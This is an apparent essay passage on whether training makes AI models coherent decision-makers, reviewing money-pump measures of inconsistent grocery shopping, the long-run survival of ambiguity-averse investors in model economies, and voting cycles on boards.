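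Coherent behaviour is also unreliable evidence that a model was often punished for exploitable bets during training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares 20 models on risky choices and finds that reasoning models are close to rational and insensitive to the order of the options or to whether the choice involves gains or losses. Conversational models are less rational and more sensitive to these features. Comparisons between matched open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference. A mathematics problem with one answer contains no paired bets, so a model may learn to choose consistently without ever being punished for an exploitable sequence.

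Contradictions across separate chats are only weak evidence about how often training punished exploitable betting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model would contradict itself across chats with a probability of 90% if its training rarely punished such betting, and 70% if it often did. The second figure is high because punishment within episodes needn't affect separate chats. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of training equally likely should, after seeing the contradictions, raise the probability of rare punishment from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

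Comparing one model before and after a known stage of reinforcement learning would give much stronger evidence. The wording, reasoning setting and model size could stay the same, and the developer would know which tasks the model was trained on in between. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because developers keep so many of their training tasks confidential.

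## Field evidence from shoppers, investors and institutions

Shoppers, investors and company boards make choices with real money at stake, and no experimenter designs those choices to exploit them. If inconsistent choosers lose a lot in these settings, inconsistency may lead to losses in ordinary environments even when nobody designed them that way. The most detailed measurements come from supermarkets.

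### Money pumps at the checkout

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum estimated how much money a trader could extract from shoppers whose purchases imply inconsistent preferences.

| | Coffee price | Cereal price | Household buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $3 | $2 | 4 coffee, 3 cereal | $18 | $17 |
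| April | $2 | $3 | 3 coffee, 4 cereal | $18 | $17 |

In March, the household paid $18 when it could have had April's basket for $17, so it seems to prefer March's basket. In April, it paid $18 when it could have had March's basket for $17, which suggests the opposite preference. No stable preferences explain both choices if the household prefers more food to less. A trader who could buy each basket at the other month's prices would pay $34 and could sell both to the household for $36. The money pump index is this $2 profit divided by the $36 the household spent, or 5.6%.

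Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. About 80% of households (396) contradicted themselves at least once. The index averaged about 6%, or about $12.80 of the average $213 a month spent on food. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

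The 6% applies only to the periods involved in a contradiction, not to the whole food budget. Households averaged only about three contradictory pairs out of the 325 possible among 26 periods. A trader who exploited all three could have made roughly $77 over the two years, or 1.4% of what the household spent on food. Echenique and colleagues call this trader fictional and take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of a market.

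An older index, from the economist Sidney Afriat, measures the loss as wasted spending instead of a trader's profit. It is the smallest percentage by which the household's budgets must be reduced, when checking what else it could have afforded, for the contradictions to disappear. The index is again 5.6% in the coffee example, but it averaged 2.6% for pairs of periods in the supermarket data. Wasted spending is closer to what a training reward might measure, since a household can waste money without anyone exploiting it.

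Even these small figures may overstate the inconsistency, because the data contain shelf prices and some households paid less by using coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors as variable as the coupon discounts, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. They could reject it for about 5% of the contradictions only when they assumed errors a fifth as large, although they concede that their test rejects too rarely.

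When 494 simulated households divided their budgets at random, only three or four contradicted themselves. So a record with few contradictions doesn't show that the chooser is consistent. The choices on offer may not have exposed the inconsistency, and the same could happen just as easily in a set of training tasks.

Later work has mostly dealt with computation. A contradiction can run through three or more baskets, and 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four. In a comment on the paper, also called *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the exact mean and median are too hard to compute for large datasets. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, instead randomly samples groups of cycles and corrects for how often each length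 comes up. On the same data, his average is 6.07%, against 6.10% when only cycles of up to four are checked. Contradictions within a household varied more, with the smallest averaging 3.4% and the largest 9.4%.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between how consistently people chose in a supermarket and how consistently they chose in an experiment, on any of four indices. The study covered 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and used two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases. In the experiment, each customer divided tokens between two accounts, one of which would be chosen at random to pay out, at 22 different exchange rates. Noise may be part of the reason for the lack of correlation, since only 23% of the customers were distinguishable from random choosers in the shop at the 5% significance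 level, compared with 77% in the experiment. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that pressure towards consistency in one kind of task would carry over to another, although the study compares different people and doesn't track what any of them learned.

Inconsistent supermarket choices are also a different failing from set-valued belief. An agent that follows the worst-case rule scores every bundle of bets by its lowest expected value, so its choices from separate menus never form a cycle. Its money pump index would be zero, even though it might refuse both of Elga's rain bets when offered them one at a time. An agent that follows maximality could produce cycles, because it may choose either way between bundles it can't rank. The supermarket figures therefore have some bearing on permissive rules such as maximality, but almost none on the worst-case rule.

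### Investors who dislike unknown odds

Economists have studied the worst-case rule in financial markets, where they call a dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. An investor whose credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 won't pay more than 10 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if H is true, and won't sell one for less than 80 cents. Between those prices, the investor doesn't trade. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, credit this result to Dow and da Costa Werlang and point out that it assumes the investor knows the price when deciding. In many markets, people submit limit orders, such as "buy if the price is 30 cents or less". Greinecker and Kuzmics show that an ambiguity-averse investor who trades this way behaves just as some expected-utility maximiser would. A limit order is a plan that covers many prices at once, so it is a little like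 the planning that kept the worst-case agent from missing the gain on the rain bets.

Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, concluded that investors this cautious usually lose wealth in the long run. His model has complete markets, where investors can buy insurance against any event, and worst-case investors compete with expected-utility maximisers who know the true probabilities. The worst-case investors' share of wealth shrinks to nothing if the economy has aggregate risk, meaning that its total output varies and somebody must bear the variation.

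*Survival and Uncertainty through Variational Preferences* (Da Silva, 2015) gives an example with two investors in an economy that produces 1 unit in a poor period and 2 units in a rich one. Each kind of period has a probability of one half. One investor knows these probabilities. The other has credences from 1/3 to 2/3 that the next period will be poor and follows the worst-case rule. The investors are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption is always worth the same to them.

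The cautious investor would like to consume the same amount in every period, but the other investor would then have to absorb all the variation and will charge for doing so. At the resulting prices, the cautious investor still consumes slightly more in rich periods. Poor periods are therefore its worst case, and it trades as if they had a probability of 2/3, so it keeps buying insurance that is overpriced on average. The ratio of its consumption to its rival's rises by a third after each poor period and falls by a third after each rich one, so one of each reduces the ratio to 8/9 of its previous value. After 50 of each, the ratio is about 0.3% of its starting value.

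So the investor loses its wealth by paying others to bear risk that it can't avoid for free, not by staying out of trades or losing to a bookie. If output were the same in every period, both investors could have steady consumption without paying for insurance, and the cautious one would survive. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016) summarises Condie's conditions for survival, which are that the true probabilities lie strictly inside the investor's set and that the investor is completely insured. An investor in that position has no lasting effect on prices.

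An investor with a single credence of 2/3 in a poor period would lose wealth at the same rate as the worst-case investor, so Condie's theorem doesn't prove that markets eliminate set-valued beliefs. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) make a related objection in the working paper *Survival with Ambiguity*. The expected-utility maximisers in Condie's model know the true odds and the worst-case investors don't, so the worst-case investors' losses might come from ignorance rather than from a dislike of unknown odds. Da Silva shows that investors with a milder aversion to unknown odds can survive. In one of his examples, the investor discounts the threat from credences far from the truth. If the discount is large enough relative to the aggregate risk, the investor trades as though it had the correct single credence.

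To separate the two explanations, Guerdjikova and Sciubba gave all investors the same correct information. The odds are drawn at random, everyone knows how likely each draw is, and some investors dislike not knowing which odds they face. In the published version (2015), these investors' survival depends on whether they can learn the odds and on how their aversion changes as they get richer. The table compares the results with Condie's. In every row, the competitors are equally patient expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs.

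| Investor | Economy | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Aggregate risk | Loses all wealth |
| Worst-case rule, truth inside its set | No aggregate risk | Survives, no effect on prices |
| Averse to unknown odds, correct information | Learnable odds, or no aggregate risk | Survives, no effect on prices |
| The same, with aversion that stays constant or grows with wealth | Odds keep changing, aggregate risk | Loses all wealth |
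| The same, with aversion that falls fast enough with wealth | Odds keep changing, aggregate risk | Survives and drives out its competitors |

The last row is surprising because these investors also trade as if they had slightly wrong beliefs. They make up for it by saving more, and their urge to save is strongest when they are poor. In the example with poor and rich periods, Da Silva's investors discount the next period by a factor of 0.5. If the cautious investor used about 0.53 instead, its extra saving would exactly offset its bad insurance purchases. With any higher factor, it would eventually own nearly everything.

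However, this doesn't show that set-valued beliefs can win. Guerdjikova and Sciubba's investors attach a probability to each possible set of odds, so they have a single average credence in every event and merely dislike the spread around it. *Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Araujo, da Silva and Faro, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion for markets that allow but penalise bankruptcy. Equilibrium requires investors' average beliefs to converge, but their attitudes to unknown odds can keep differing. All of these results are theorems about model economies, so they don't show how real cautious investors have fared.

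### Boards and democracies

A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's are consistent. Bales gives the example of a three-member board voting on three options.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a company board, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. If the board paid a little for each change, it could end up back where it started with less money. Democracies can do something similar when successive governments have different preferences. Yet companies with voting boards survive ruthless competition, and democracies survive rivalry between states. Bales suggests two explanations, which could both be true. The exploitability may do little harm in practice, or these procedures may have benefits that outweigh it.

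It seems plausible that voting cycles cost boards little. If three members rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. A cycle loses the company money only if the board keeps reopening the question, and boards mostly vote once and move on. Offsetting benefits seem more important for democracies, because reversals can be expensive. A government that cancels a half-built railway wastes what its predecessor spent, but voters may well accept some waste in return for the power to remove bad governments.

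Bales calls these arguments "handwavey" and has no figures for the losses the cycles cause. Successful institutions might have done even better with a more consistent procedure. Their survival is decent evidence that institutions can survive competition despite some exploitable patterns, but it doesn't show how many such patterns they can survive or how large the losses can be.

A board that accepts a proposal only if every member is in favour is a closer analogy for set-valued belief than majority voting. If its members' credences in rain ran from 0.1 to 0.8, at least one would object to bet A and another to bet B, and the board would miss the sure gain of 5. Similarly, *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2025) shows that an economy of expected-utility maximisers who disagree about probabilities can behave like a single ambiguity-averse agent. An observer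 who saw only the group's choices might conclude that its members had set-valued beliefs, even though each had a single credence.

### Selection by wealth and training by reward

The investors in these models never change their rules. A cautious investor that loses nearly all its wealth stays just as cautious but has less effect on the market. Training changes the rule itself, which could remove a harmful habit much faster. But an agent trained by a policy gradient has to try the better series of choices before reward can reinforce it, whereas in a market, a rival that already makes better choices can take over the wealth. An investor that always refused both rain bets would fall behind one that accepted them, but training might barely change the same habit in an agent.

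Wealth also compounds, while rewards from separate episodes usually just add up. Suppose a bet on a fair coin either triples the stake or loses it. An investor who stakes everything each time gains 50% on average per bet, but almost certainly ends up with nothing. If every episode offered an agent this bet with a fresh stake, training would favour staking everything. Some caution that helps an investor survive could therefore reduce an agent's reward.

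The settings also differ in how many agents look for mistakes to exploit. Nobody buys April's basket at March's prices and resells it to the household at April's prices, so shoppers' inconsistent choices are close to the hypothetical exploitation that Bales discounts. Financial markets contain many arbitrageurs who profit from inconsistent prices, which fits Udell's view that other agents add to the pressure for coherence. Condie's result doesn't depend on arbitrageurs, though, because his cautious investors lose wealth through ordinary purchases of insurance.

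Most training tasks are probably more like the supermarket, since graders and simulated customers don't look for inconsistent choices to exploit. But a household's budget doesn't automatically correct its shopping habits. If an agent did the same shopping and its reward was a fixed value for each basket minus the price, training could gradually remove the waste even if no trader exploited it.
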